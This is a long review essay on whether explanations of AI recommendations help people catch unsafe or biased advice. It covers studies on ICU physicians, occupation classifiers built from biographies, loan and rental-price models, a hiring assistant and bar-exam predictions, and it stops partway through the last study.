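In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested whether physicians pay more attention to explanations when the advice is bad. They put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room. The patient was a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation on a large screen and could change their doses.

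Each physician treated six patients. The recommendation was safe for four of them and a dangerous overdose or underdose for the other two. Four explanations appeared alongside it:

- the five features that contributed most to the recommendation
- the most influential examples from the training data
- the predicted effect of a different dose on the risk of death
- a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

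Physicians looked at the screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe recommendations. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, not a significant difference. The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but apparently not because they studied the explanations more closely.

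The sample was too small to rule out a real difference in attention to the explanations. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case. The explanations gave no special clue that the advice was dangerous, so physicians would have gained little by looking harder at them. The study therefore can't show whether a revealing explanation would have helped.

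Physicians seem able to catch bad advice by judging the advice itself. An extreme dose looks wrong to someone who prescribes the drug regularly, but a pneumonia diagnosis in an 82-year-old looks normal. If physicians mostly rely on this check, they will tend to miss biased predictions that match their expectations.

Asking physicians whether they like an explanation wouldn't reveal the problem. The participants rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

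### How rarely researchers measure the effect on decisions

Clinical studies of explanations have become more common, but few test what happens when the model is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Of these, 34 explicitly measured the effect on decisions or accuracy, but only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model got wrong.

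Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, but improved safety in only two of the six that measured safety. Of the other four, two found that explanations reduced safety, one found no effect and one had mixed results. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and clinicians who trusted Jabbour's biased models more would presumably have made more mistakes.

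The review also counts 23 of the 34 decision studies as positive, which probably overstates the benefit of explanations. One of its examples is the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that came from seeing the model's prediction rather than the explanation. The studies had a median of only ten clinicians, and about 60% had a high risk of bias. The review doesn't include the study by Jabbour and colleagues, which had almost four times as many participants as the largest study it covers.

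The gap is even wider for imaging at the point of care, such as handheld ultrasound and mobile X-ray units, where users often aren't imaging specialists. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies with about 78,000 patients. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, and only two showed them to users. None tested whether users understood the explanations or whether the explanations affected their decisions.

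### Explanations that might work better

The most promising results come from explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. Both of the positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues are from studies led by Federico Cabitza. In the first (2024), 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the second (2025), ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the model's reliability.

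This is encouraging, but it comes from 26 clinicians and a single research team. Examples can also mislead people. In a study by Gallée and colleagues (2024), explanations based on typical examples and named attributes made six clinicians more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. Adding detail doesn't seem to help either. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model, and the clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate than with the simplest version.

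Nobody has tested these alternatives on Jabbour's biased models. Showing doctors similar past cases might not expose the pneumonia model's bias, because a system that compares patients by their bones would probably retrieve other old people, which doctors wouldn't find odd. A statement that the model predicts pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over would be much harder to misread. It would be closer to the explanations Dodge and colleagues gave people when a different race would have changed the prediction.

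Researchers can find that pattern without a heatmap or a clinician. Jabbour recommends that they check models for biased behaviour before hospitals use them, and comparing predictions for patients in their seventies and eighties would have exposed the pneumonia model's bias. The COPD model's bias would be harder to find, because few people would think to compare X-rays by the filter applied to them.

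## Professor or teacher, with the same stereotyped errors explained in two ways

Jabbour and colleagues compared heatmaps with no heatmaps. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) instead compared two explanations of the same recommendations, one that looked sensible and one that looked biased. The first highlighted words related to the task, such as "research" and "students", and the second highlighted words related to gender, such as "she" and "husband". People thought the model with gendered highlights was much less fair and rejected more of its recommendations. Neither set of highlights made their decisions more accurate.

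### Biographies with the job title removed

The participants had to decide from a short online biography whether someone was a professor or a teacher. The biographies came from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bias in Bios*. Recruiters often browse websites to work out what potential candidates do, and software that misidentifies someone's occupation can hide a qualified person from them.

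De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that started with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This produced 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. They deleted each biography's first sentence because it stated the occupation, then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from the pronouns, which leaves out non-binary people.

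The classifiers tended to do worse on people whose gender was rare in their occupation. For example, 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data were women. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons found by a recruiter who relied on it.

### Two classifiers that agreed on fourteen biographies

Schoeffer and colleagues used only the professors and teachers. In the data, 55% of the professors are men and 60% of the teachers are women, in line with the stereotype. They trained two classifiers on equal numbers of each occupation:

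- **Task-relevant:** this classifier could use only 543 words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". Each is more common in biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any other occupation, for both men and women.
- **Gendered:** this one could use only the 214 words that best predicted a person's gender. They include pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering".

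The two vocabularies shared no words. LIME then highlighted the words that mattered most to each prediction, using stronger colours for more important words. Words that pointed to "professor" were blue, and words that pointed to "teacher" were orange.

The task-relevant classifier was better overall, with an F1 score of 0.87 compared with 0.77 for the other. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But the researchers chose biographies on which both classifiers gave the same answer with similar confidence, and left out those on which either classifier's confidence was above 80%. Only 690 of 16,221 biographies met these and a few other conditions, and the researchers narrowed them down by hand to 14.

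| Person | True occupation | Both classifiers' answer | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |

All six errors follow the stereotype. The recommendations are right for the other eight biographies, so someone who always followed them would score 57.1%.

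The researchers recruited 600 people online and randomly assigned them in equal proportions to see task-relevant highlights, gendered highlights or none. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies and recommendations, and earned a five-pence bonus for each correct answer. Afterwards, the people who had seen highlights rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that those procedures upheld ethical standards, and that considering the highlighted words was fair.

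### Fairer-looking explanations and less equal errors

| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1–5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors wrongly labelled as teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers wrongly labelled as professors | 19.0 points | wider | narrower |

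The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.26), and all three groups did about as well as someone who followed every recommendation. People overrode a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones, so they had some ability to spot errors, but the highlights didn't improve it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes many earlier experiments in which explanations also failed to help people rely on AI when they should, or made this worse.

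The gender gaps are the differences in how often people made the same mistake about men and women. Without highlights, people wrongly labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. They wrongly labelled 58.9% of the men teachers as professors, compared with 39.9% of the women. These gaps are large, but following every recommendation would have been much worse, mislabelling three of the four women professors and none of the men.

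Gendered highlights halved the gap among professors, because people became less likely to mislabel women as teachers and more likely to mislabel men. Task-relevant highlights widened both gaps, mainly because people became more willing to accept that a man was a professor. They made significantly fewer corrective overrides for men (p = 0.011), so more male teachers remained mislabeled as professors.

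Schoeffer and colleagues describe this as reinforcing stereotypes, which is true of the gaps. But people who saw task-relevant highlights also wrongly labelled more of the women teachers as professors, which goes against the stereotype. These highlights seem to have made people more likely to answer "professor" in general, and to have benefited men more.

### Why gendered highlights didn't help people find the errors

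People who saw gendered highlights overrode more recommendations than people who saw task-relevant highlights. They overrode more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones, and the ratio between the two didn't improve.

This can make errors more equal without making them rarer. Suppose a recruiter sees six women whom a model labels as teachers, three of whom are really professors. If she accepts every label, she gets three right. Now suppose the word "she" is highlighted in each biography, and the recruiter responds by rejecting two of the six labels. Because the word is in all six biographies, it doesn't help her identify the wrong labels. On average, she corrects one error and makes a new one, so she still gets three right but overlooks two women professors instead of three.

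The highlights gave people a reason to doubt the model but no evidence about the person's occupation, because the word "she" is irrelevant whether the woman is a professor or a teacher. To find out which she is, people had to read the biography, which they could have done without the highlights.

A gap can also narrow because the better-off group does worse. This accounts for part of the fall from 19.3 to 9.7 points, since people who saw gendered highlights rejected more correct recommendations for men than those who saw none (though the evidence for this is weak, at p = 0.078). The narrower gap still has some value, because if a hiring process overlooks some professors, it is better that they aren't mostly women. But advocates of human oversight usually hope that people will catch the model's mistakes, which is a different benefit. The result also depends on the model's errors following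 the stereotype. If nearly all the women it labelled as teachers really were teachers, the same suspicion would mostly create errors.

### Judging a model by its words

The two groups saw identical recommendations, so the one-point difference in their fairness ratings must come from the highlights. People apparently judged fairness by whether the highlighted words looked relevant to the job. They therefore saw the model that highlighted "research" as fair, but not the one that highlighted "husband", although both made the same six errors.

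The participants' low rating of the gendered classifier was arguably reasonable as a judgment of the model as a whole. Using pronouns to guess people's jobs is a bad idea, and this classifier was less accurate across the full data. The researchers had picked out the unusual cases on which it did no worse than the other one. The participants' larger mistake was to take relevant words as a sign that the other classifier's answers were safe.

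People who gave the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of the recommendations on average, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Both kinds of override became more common as ratings fell, in about the same proportion. A low rating therefore showed that someone had rejected many recommendations, but not whether they had been right to reject them.

This is only a correlation. The researchers asked about fairness at the end so that the questions wouldn't influence people's decisions, but the decisions could then have influenced the answers. Someone who kept disagreeing with the model might have concluded that it was biased. The comparison between the groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the highlights at random. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that a company could exploit the effect. A fairwashed explanation that hides a model's use of gender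 could make people both think better of the model and follow its recommendations more.

### Fairness through unawareness

The ratings fit fairness through unawareness, the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use sensitive information such as gender. However, leaving such information out is neither sufficient nor necessary for fair outcomes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies isn't enough to eliminate the gender gaps. When they retrained their classifiers without these words, the gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same. But some gaps remained very large, and they still followed the gender balance of each occupation. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

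The remaining words still carried information about gender. Classifiers trained on the edited biographies predicted the person's gender correctly 66–68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the occupation classifiers, a neural network, gave more attention weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a curtain. The curtain helps, but the judges can still hear the candidates' shoes, so some orchestras also put down a carpet. Too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. Researchers have also tried editing gender out of a language model trained on the same biographies.

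*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a starker historical example. Until the 1960s, American officials used literacy tests that didn't mention race to stop Black people from voting.

They also give the best-known argument that unawareness isn't necessary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, ignores gender. But women reoffend less often than men with similar records. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of seven were about as risky as men with a score of five. A judge who detained everyone above a certain score would lock up some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin avoids this by using tools that take gender into account.

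A serious objection is that nobody should spend longer in jail because of their sex, however accurate the prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel's answer depends on holding everyone to the same standard of risk. If they are right, an explanation that highlighted "female" in a defendant's file would show the judge the part of the model that protects her. A judge who reacted as the participants did to gendered words would then override the model for the wrong reason.

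In a milder example from the biographies, the neural network placed some attention on the word "women" even in occupations where it did equally well on both genders. So using gendered words doesn't always produce a performance gap, and highlighting those words can't show whether it has.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling people more directly how fair a model is, for instance by showing how its errors differ between groups. For these 14 biographies, that would mean warning people that the model often mistakes female professors for teachers and male teachers for professors. People would then know which recommendations to check but would still have to work out which ones were wrong.

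### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Perhaps the problem is with post-hoc explanations, and people would do better with models they could understand directly. Rudin (2018) makes the most influential argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She points out that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Any explanation of a model too complicated to understand must therefore be wrong in places, and users can't tell where. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which necessarily matches what the model computes.

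Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. For tables of data with meaningful columns, she argues, there is often no significant difference. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but in the Broward County data it is about as accurate as a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
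- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Anyone can see that this model uses sex, and can argue about whether it should. Rudin thinks that bias is much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

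The professor and teacher experiment largely avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues chose logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, so that the highlights would be faithful to the model. The highlights still didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

Rudin could reply that the participants never saw the models. They saw highlights in one biography at a time, from classifiers that use hundreds of words, which is hardly what she means by interpretable. If a company's managers had read the full list of gendered words, they would probably have refused to use that classifier. Stopping a bad model before it advises anyone is a real advantage. But the managers would probably have accepted the task-relevant list, because "faculty" and "kindergarten" are good reasons to call someone a professor or a teacher. Finding the errors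 that come with those words requires comparing the model's answers for men and women.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence about showing people the inside of a simple model. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights.

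People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but no better at following them when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights, including the bathroom weight that caused the mistake, stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't.

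Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note that its layout was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model's mistakes better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model. This suggests that hiring could easily be improved by having recruiters read the biography and decide before they see a recommendation.

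These results concern house prices and don't show that interpretable models are useless to the analysts who build and check them. Rudin and colleagues' *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges that experiments of this kind have had "sometimes nonintuitive results", but still supports the proposal to restrict black boxes. Rudin's argument is stronger as advice about which models to build than as a prediction of what users will notice.

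Faithfulness does matter to users, up to a point. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. They varied how much the highlights overlapped with the part that determined the decision. People did worse when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was complete. But even with complete overlap, only some people predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

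### Lay people, one task and selected biographies

The participants weren't recruiters, who might know more about what distinguishes a professor's biography from a teacher's and would have more at stake than a few pence. But it isn't clear that recruiters would be better at noticing bias. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), HR employees and job seekers used a tool for assessing the fairness of an algorithm, and their results didn't differ significantly. Most people found a bias, but not because they understood it. The best predictor of success was how long they spent on the task.

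The experiment also covers only one ambiguous decision. In every group, people were more willing to override the label "teacher" than "professor", perhaps because it seemed kinder to give someone the more prestigious job. A choice between two occupations of similar status might produce different shifts. Each participant also saw only one type of highlight, whereas a real model would probably highlight both "research" and "she" in the same biography.

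The most important limitation is the choice of biographies. The model was wrong about six of the 14, and all six errors followed the stereotype, so people lost very little accuracy by rejecting its advice more or less at random. If a model were right nine times out of ten, about nine out of ten random overrides would be mistakes. Gendered highlights on such a model could still make errors more equal between men and women, but they would also lead to many more errors.

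## Loan decisions biased through gender or through women's colleges

An explanation of a loan decision might list the applicant's gender or college beside ordinary features such as occupation and loan size. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations on models biased against women. People who saw the explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, even when the explanations made them more aware that the model was unfair.

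### A gender column or a college column

The data came from about 14,000 small loans on the lending website Prosper. Borrowers had repaid some on time and fallen behind on the rest. American lenders can't legally consider gender, so the data had no gender column, and the researchers added an invented one. They assigned genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, to imitate historical records biased against women.

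They also assigned each applicant a college, either a women's college, such as Bryn Mawr, or a co-educational one. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so that prestige wouldn't affect people's judgments.

The researchers then trained logistic regression models with either the gender column or the college column. The models with the college column never received gender, so an attribution that is true to the model could not give gender any credit, as with race in the neighbourhood example. But these models learned to count attending a women's college against an applicant.

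The explanation was a bar chart of feature contributions, with blue bars for features that pointed towards repaying on time and red bars for those that pointed towards being late. For a numeric feature such as the loan amount, the bar's length was the applicant's value multiplied by the model's weight, which is close to what marginal SHAP would give for such a simple model. The chart showed five ordinary features (loan amount, purpose, occupation, employment status and state) plus either gender or college.

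The 350 participants were American crowd workers. Of these, 206 saw the charts, and the other 144 saw only the applicants' details and the model's predictions. Each person judged ten applicants, answered questions about the model's fairness, read about its bias, and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. If a lender approved only the applicants predicted to repay on time, women's approval rate would be 0.67 times men's. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact under American anti-discrimination law.

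Participants predicted whether each applicant would repay on time, and the researchers treated a yes as an approval. The researchers did not mention fairness until participants had finished their first ten predictions.

### What the charts changed

The table shows the effect of adding charts during the first ten decisions.

| | Bias through gender | Bias through college |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the model was fair across genders (1–5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
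| Approvals of women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Approvals of men | −4 points (not significant) | 0 |
| Parity (women's approval rate divided by men's) | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Estimated accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

People readily recognised the bias when the chart had a bar for gender. When it had a bar for college instead, they considered the model just as fair as people without charts did, but found it significantly more predictable. People who generally trusted AI were especially likely to rate the college model as fair.

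Participants' decisions were still closer to parity than the model's in every condition. They corrected some of the model's bias without charts, and the charts made them correct less of it.

The result for gender is surprising after the biography experiment, where gendered highlights made people override the model more and narrowed the gender gap. The results may differ because gender was now only one of six bars, so someone who disapproved of using gender could still reject a woman because of her occupation or loan size. One participant did almost this, agreeing that a woman would be late and citing the many negatives "aside from gender".

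The scoring may also exaggerate the fall in approvals. The researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreeing with the model, so a neutral answer about a woman whom the model expected to be late counted as a rejection. Some people who saw the gender bar wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and they tended to answer "complete" or "neutral" for women, so part of the 13-point fall could be hesitation.

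### Accuracy on records that contain the bias

On the researchers' measure, people became more accurate as they approved fewer women. But this measure depends on the invented link between gender and repayment. Nobody knows whether an applicant with an invented gender "really" repaid, so Goyal and colleagues estimated the probability with Bayes' rule:

P(repaid | other features, gender) ∝ P(repaid | gender) × P(repaid | other features) / P(repaid)

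Suppose that half of all borrowers repay on time, and that a man and a woman submit identical applications. Ignoring gender, each has a 55% chance of repaying on time. The formula lowers the woman's chance to 45% and raises the man's to 65%. Approving both applicants then gives an expected accuracy of 55%, while approving only the man gives 60%, so discriminating between two identical applicants counts as better judgment.

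The higher accuracy shows that people's decisions matched the records better. If the records accurately showed who repays, a lender who decided this way would make fewer bad loans, though using gender would still be illegal. The lender would also turn away more good borrowers, since the charts raised the rejection rate among reliable applicants by seven percentage points in the gender condition.

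If the records reflect past discrimination, the gain in accuracy is worth even less. Women might have fallen behind on payments more often because an earlier lender charged them higher interest. A model that matched those records more closely would punish women again for how that lender treated them. The accuracy figure is the same whether or not the records reflect discrimination, so a lender can't use it to tell which is the case.

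### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, all participants read that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this broke the 80% rule. In the college condition, about half also saw how strongly each college was associated with men or women. The others got a general warning that models can use proxies, such as zip codes for race.

The next table shows how people's answers changed between the first and second sets of applicants. Bold figures are statistically significant.

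| Biased feature | Charts | Disclosure | Fairness rating | Approvals of women | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | −0.01 | **+8 points** | +0.09 |
| College | No | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
| College | No | Bias and colleges | **−0.42** | +8 points | +0.06 |
| College | Yes | Bias | **−0.43** | **+7 points** | **+0.10** |
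| College | Yes | Bias and colleges | **−0.66** | **+10 points** | **+0.16** |

In the college condition, combining the charts with both disclosures worked best. People recognised the unfairness, more often gave it as a reason for disagreeing with the model, and approved more women. With the charts and only the bias disclosure, they also rated the model as less fair and made more equal decisions. Without the charts, the two disclosures together didn't significantly improve parity.

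Goyal and colleagues suggest that people without charts knew the model was biased but couldn't tell how the bias affected a particular applicant. The charts showed the weight on each college but not which colleges were for women. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

However, much of this improvement only undid the harm from the charts. People who saw both charts and disclosures recognised the bias more than people who saw neither, but their decisions weren't significantly more equal. Parity differed by +0.01 in the gender condition. In the college condition, it differed by +0.03 with both disclosures and −0.03 with the bias disclosure alone. Goyal and colleagues therefore don't recommend adding explanations and disclosures to make decisions fairer, but they do recommend disclosures for lenders who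 will show explanations anyway.

The evidence that disclosures work better with charts is also weaker than the table suggests. The gains in the college condition were 0.16 and 0.06, and judging by the standard errors, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Everyone also received the bias disclosure, so there was no control group to measure how much people would have changed without it, after some practice and questions about whether the model treated men and women fairly.

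Even people who knew about the colleges often didn't act on that knowledge. Many acknowledged the bias but still answered "neutral" or agreed that the woman would be late in repaying. Some had forgotten which colleges were co-educational, which is a reason to keep such information on display, as in the parole decisions discussed below.

### Did the charts help people rationalise the bias?

Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. The best evidence comes from the reasons participants wrote down. Without charts, they relied on their own opinions of the colleges, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With charts, their opinions matched how the model weighted the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another that a co-educational one was "listed as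 a good one". The colleges had similar rankings, so these participants had probably taken the colour of the bar as a sign of quality, and so treated a bias against women as a respectable reason for refusing a loan.

One participant went further after learning about the bias, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

These comments are suggestive, but people wrote them after deciding, so they may not show what caused the decisions. Rationalisation also fits the gender condition poorly. If the charts had made the bias seem reasonable, people should have kept rating the model as fair, but their ratings fell by almost a point. The charts may have persuaded some people and alarmed others. It would help to know whether the people who called the model unfair were the same ones who approved fewer women.

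A simpler possibility is that people defer more to any advice that comes with a chart. Suppose that people without charts approve 60% of women and 62% of men, while the model approves 40% and 60%. If a chart moves people a third of the way towards the model, approvals fall by about seven points for women and less than one for men, and parity falls by 0.10. These are almost exactly the changes in the college condition, although the example doesn't assume that people consider colleges at all. The starting figures are invented, but the example shows that general deference could produce the whole pattern.

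Older experiments give this idea some support. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether reviews were genuine, with help from a model that was 87% accurate. They followed the model's predictions significantly more often when they also saw random words highlighted than when they saw the prediction alone. They did so 73.4% of the time with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones, so the content of the explanation also mattered.

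*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with a simple confidence score on three tasks. For beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations helped people when the model was wrong. The researchers think this was because the model's mistakes on that task were obvious and people learned to rely on the model less.

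More recent evidence is also mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people follow correct advice more often (74.6%, compared with 69.9%) but barely changed how often they overrode wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0%). Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust and others in which nonsensical ones reduced it. People therefore often defer to charts, but whether they do depends on what the chart shows and how visible the model's mistakes are.

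A third possibility, which seems to fit the gender condition best, is that some participants used the red bar as evidence about repayment but still thought it unfair. Their task was to predict who would repay, and in these records women were late more often. One participant agreed with a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay.

Researchers could separate these readings by adding a few more groups. One group could see a chart with random bars. If parity fell as much as it did with the real chart, deference would be enough to explain the result. Another group could see the real chart without the bar for gender or college. If approvals of women did not fall, that bar must have caused the drop, which would point to rationalisation or to people using it as information. Asking people how good each college is, before and after they see the charts,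 would show whether their opinions had changed. Researchers could also take the model away and see whether people continue to decide as it did.

### Rental bids that followed a biased price model

Wang, Liang and Yin ran this last test in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023). Participants acted as travel agents, bidding for one-night stays in New York on behalf of clients. Each listing had a hidden asking price, taken from real Airbnb data. A bid below that price earned nothing, and a successful bid earned the agent half of what remained of the client's budget. The best strategy was to guess the asking price and bid just above it.

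Black hosts charged $135 a night on average, compared with $162 for White hosts with comparable listings. The researchers trained one price model that reproduced this kind of gap and another that mostly removed it. Some participants also saw the listing's features shaded by SHAP value, with red for features that raised the predicted price and blue for those that lowered it. For the more biased model, the shading showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

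The analysis covers 459 people, including a control group that had no model. The researchers measured unfairness as the average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to White hosts, as a share of the client's budget. Over the first ten listings, the median was −0.4% with the less biased model and −8.2% with the more biased one.

Explanations made the bids less fair, with the median going from −1.1% to −2.3% (p = 0.025). For two of the ten listings, which were nearly identical except for the host's race, the median went from 0 to −3.6% (p = 0.032), or about $7 on a $200 budget. Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that explanations did more to lead people to "justify" the bias as a hidden pattern in the data than to alert them to it.

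This hypothesis is much the same as Goyal and colleagues', and the same alternative explanations apply. Black hosts did ask for less, and participants earned more by guessing asking prices correctly. Someone who bid less to a Black host may just have been using this information to earn more.

The researchers also measured how far the model pulled each bid away from the control group's average and towards its own price. General deference to the model should pull bids to Black and White hosts equally. When the model's price was lower than people's own bids, explanations seemed to strengthen the pull more for Black hosts, which suggests something beyond deference, but the effect was small and not quite significant (p = 0.061). The main result is an average over both models. If people use explanations to rationalise bias, explaining the biased model should do more harm than explaining the nearly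 unbiased one, which gave them little to rationalise. Separate effects for each model would therefore be more informative.

Participants then bid on ten more listings without the model. The groups no longer differed significantly, whether or not they had used a biased model or seen explanations. Someone who had concluded that Black hosts accept lower prices could have kept bidding less for their listings, so the result fits temporary deference to the model better than a lasting change of belief. Wang, Liang and Yin offer two other reasons. Participants didn't learn how their bids had done until the end, so they couldn't tell whether the model's patterns were useful. Ten listings may also have been too few to learn from, whereas a lender's staff might use a biased model every day for years.

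### A hiring assistant that gave false reasons

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, found a lasting effect, but in an unexpected direction. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, making the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from an AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again. They saw each candidate's photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man competed with a woman, the assistant always recommended the man in half of the groups and always recommended the woman in the other half.

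Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different recommendation. A typical one was that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B had scored higher on education. This was false in the mixed pairs, because the assistant chose by gender alone and the software just looked for a score on which the rejected candidate was worse. These explanations were therefore fairwashing, unlike the charts of loan applicants, which accurately showed the weight on gender or college.

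Only eight of the 294 participants reported noticing any systematic bias. The question about bias was optional, so others may have noticed it without reporting it, but most people clearly missed a rule that never varied. The groups followed between 63% and 75% of the recommendations, with no significant difference between people who saw explanations and people who didn't (p = 0.12). If respectable-looking reasons generally make people accept biased advice, these explanations should have had a good chance of doing so.

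In the last 20 choices, people who hadn't seen explanations shifted towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, while people who had seen them shifted away from it (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations triggered reactance, a tendency to resist influence, perhaps because people had become implicitly aware of the bias. But the explanations never mentioned gender, so it is hard to see how they would have made anyone aware of it. Alternatively, repeatedly reading that a woman would have been chosen with one better score may have made the women look like near misses who deserved a chance.

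The reversal may also not be real. To rule out differences in qualifications, Kuhl and Bush counted only pairs with equal total scores. Just 130 people had seen such pairs both before and after using the assistant, leaving 31 to 37 in each group. Equal pairs were evidently uncommon, so many people's apparent change in bias is probably based on a few choices.

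## Bar-exam forecasts and fraud reviews where explanations raised confidence

The loan charts may have lowered approvals of women partly because people defer to advice that comes with supporting material, whatever that material contains. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a similar idea with a model that used only race and gender. People who saw a screen full of true but irrelevant information agreed with the model more often and trusted it more than people who saw very little information.

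### A model with one rule

The researchers used records of about 20,000 people who took the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, between 1991 and 1997. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

This rule was 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, because 94.8% of the candidates passed. The rule differs from that prediction only in predicting that Black men would fail, so it must have been wrong about most of them. Black men who passed outnumbered those who failed by 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people.

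Participants looked at eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. They all saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- **Baseline** (28 people) saw nothing else.
- **Model** (27 people) also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
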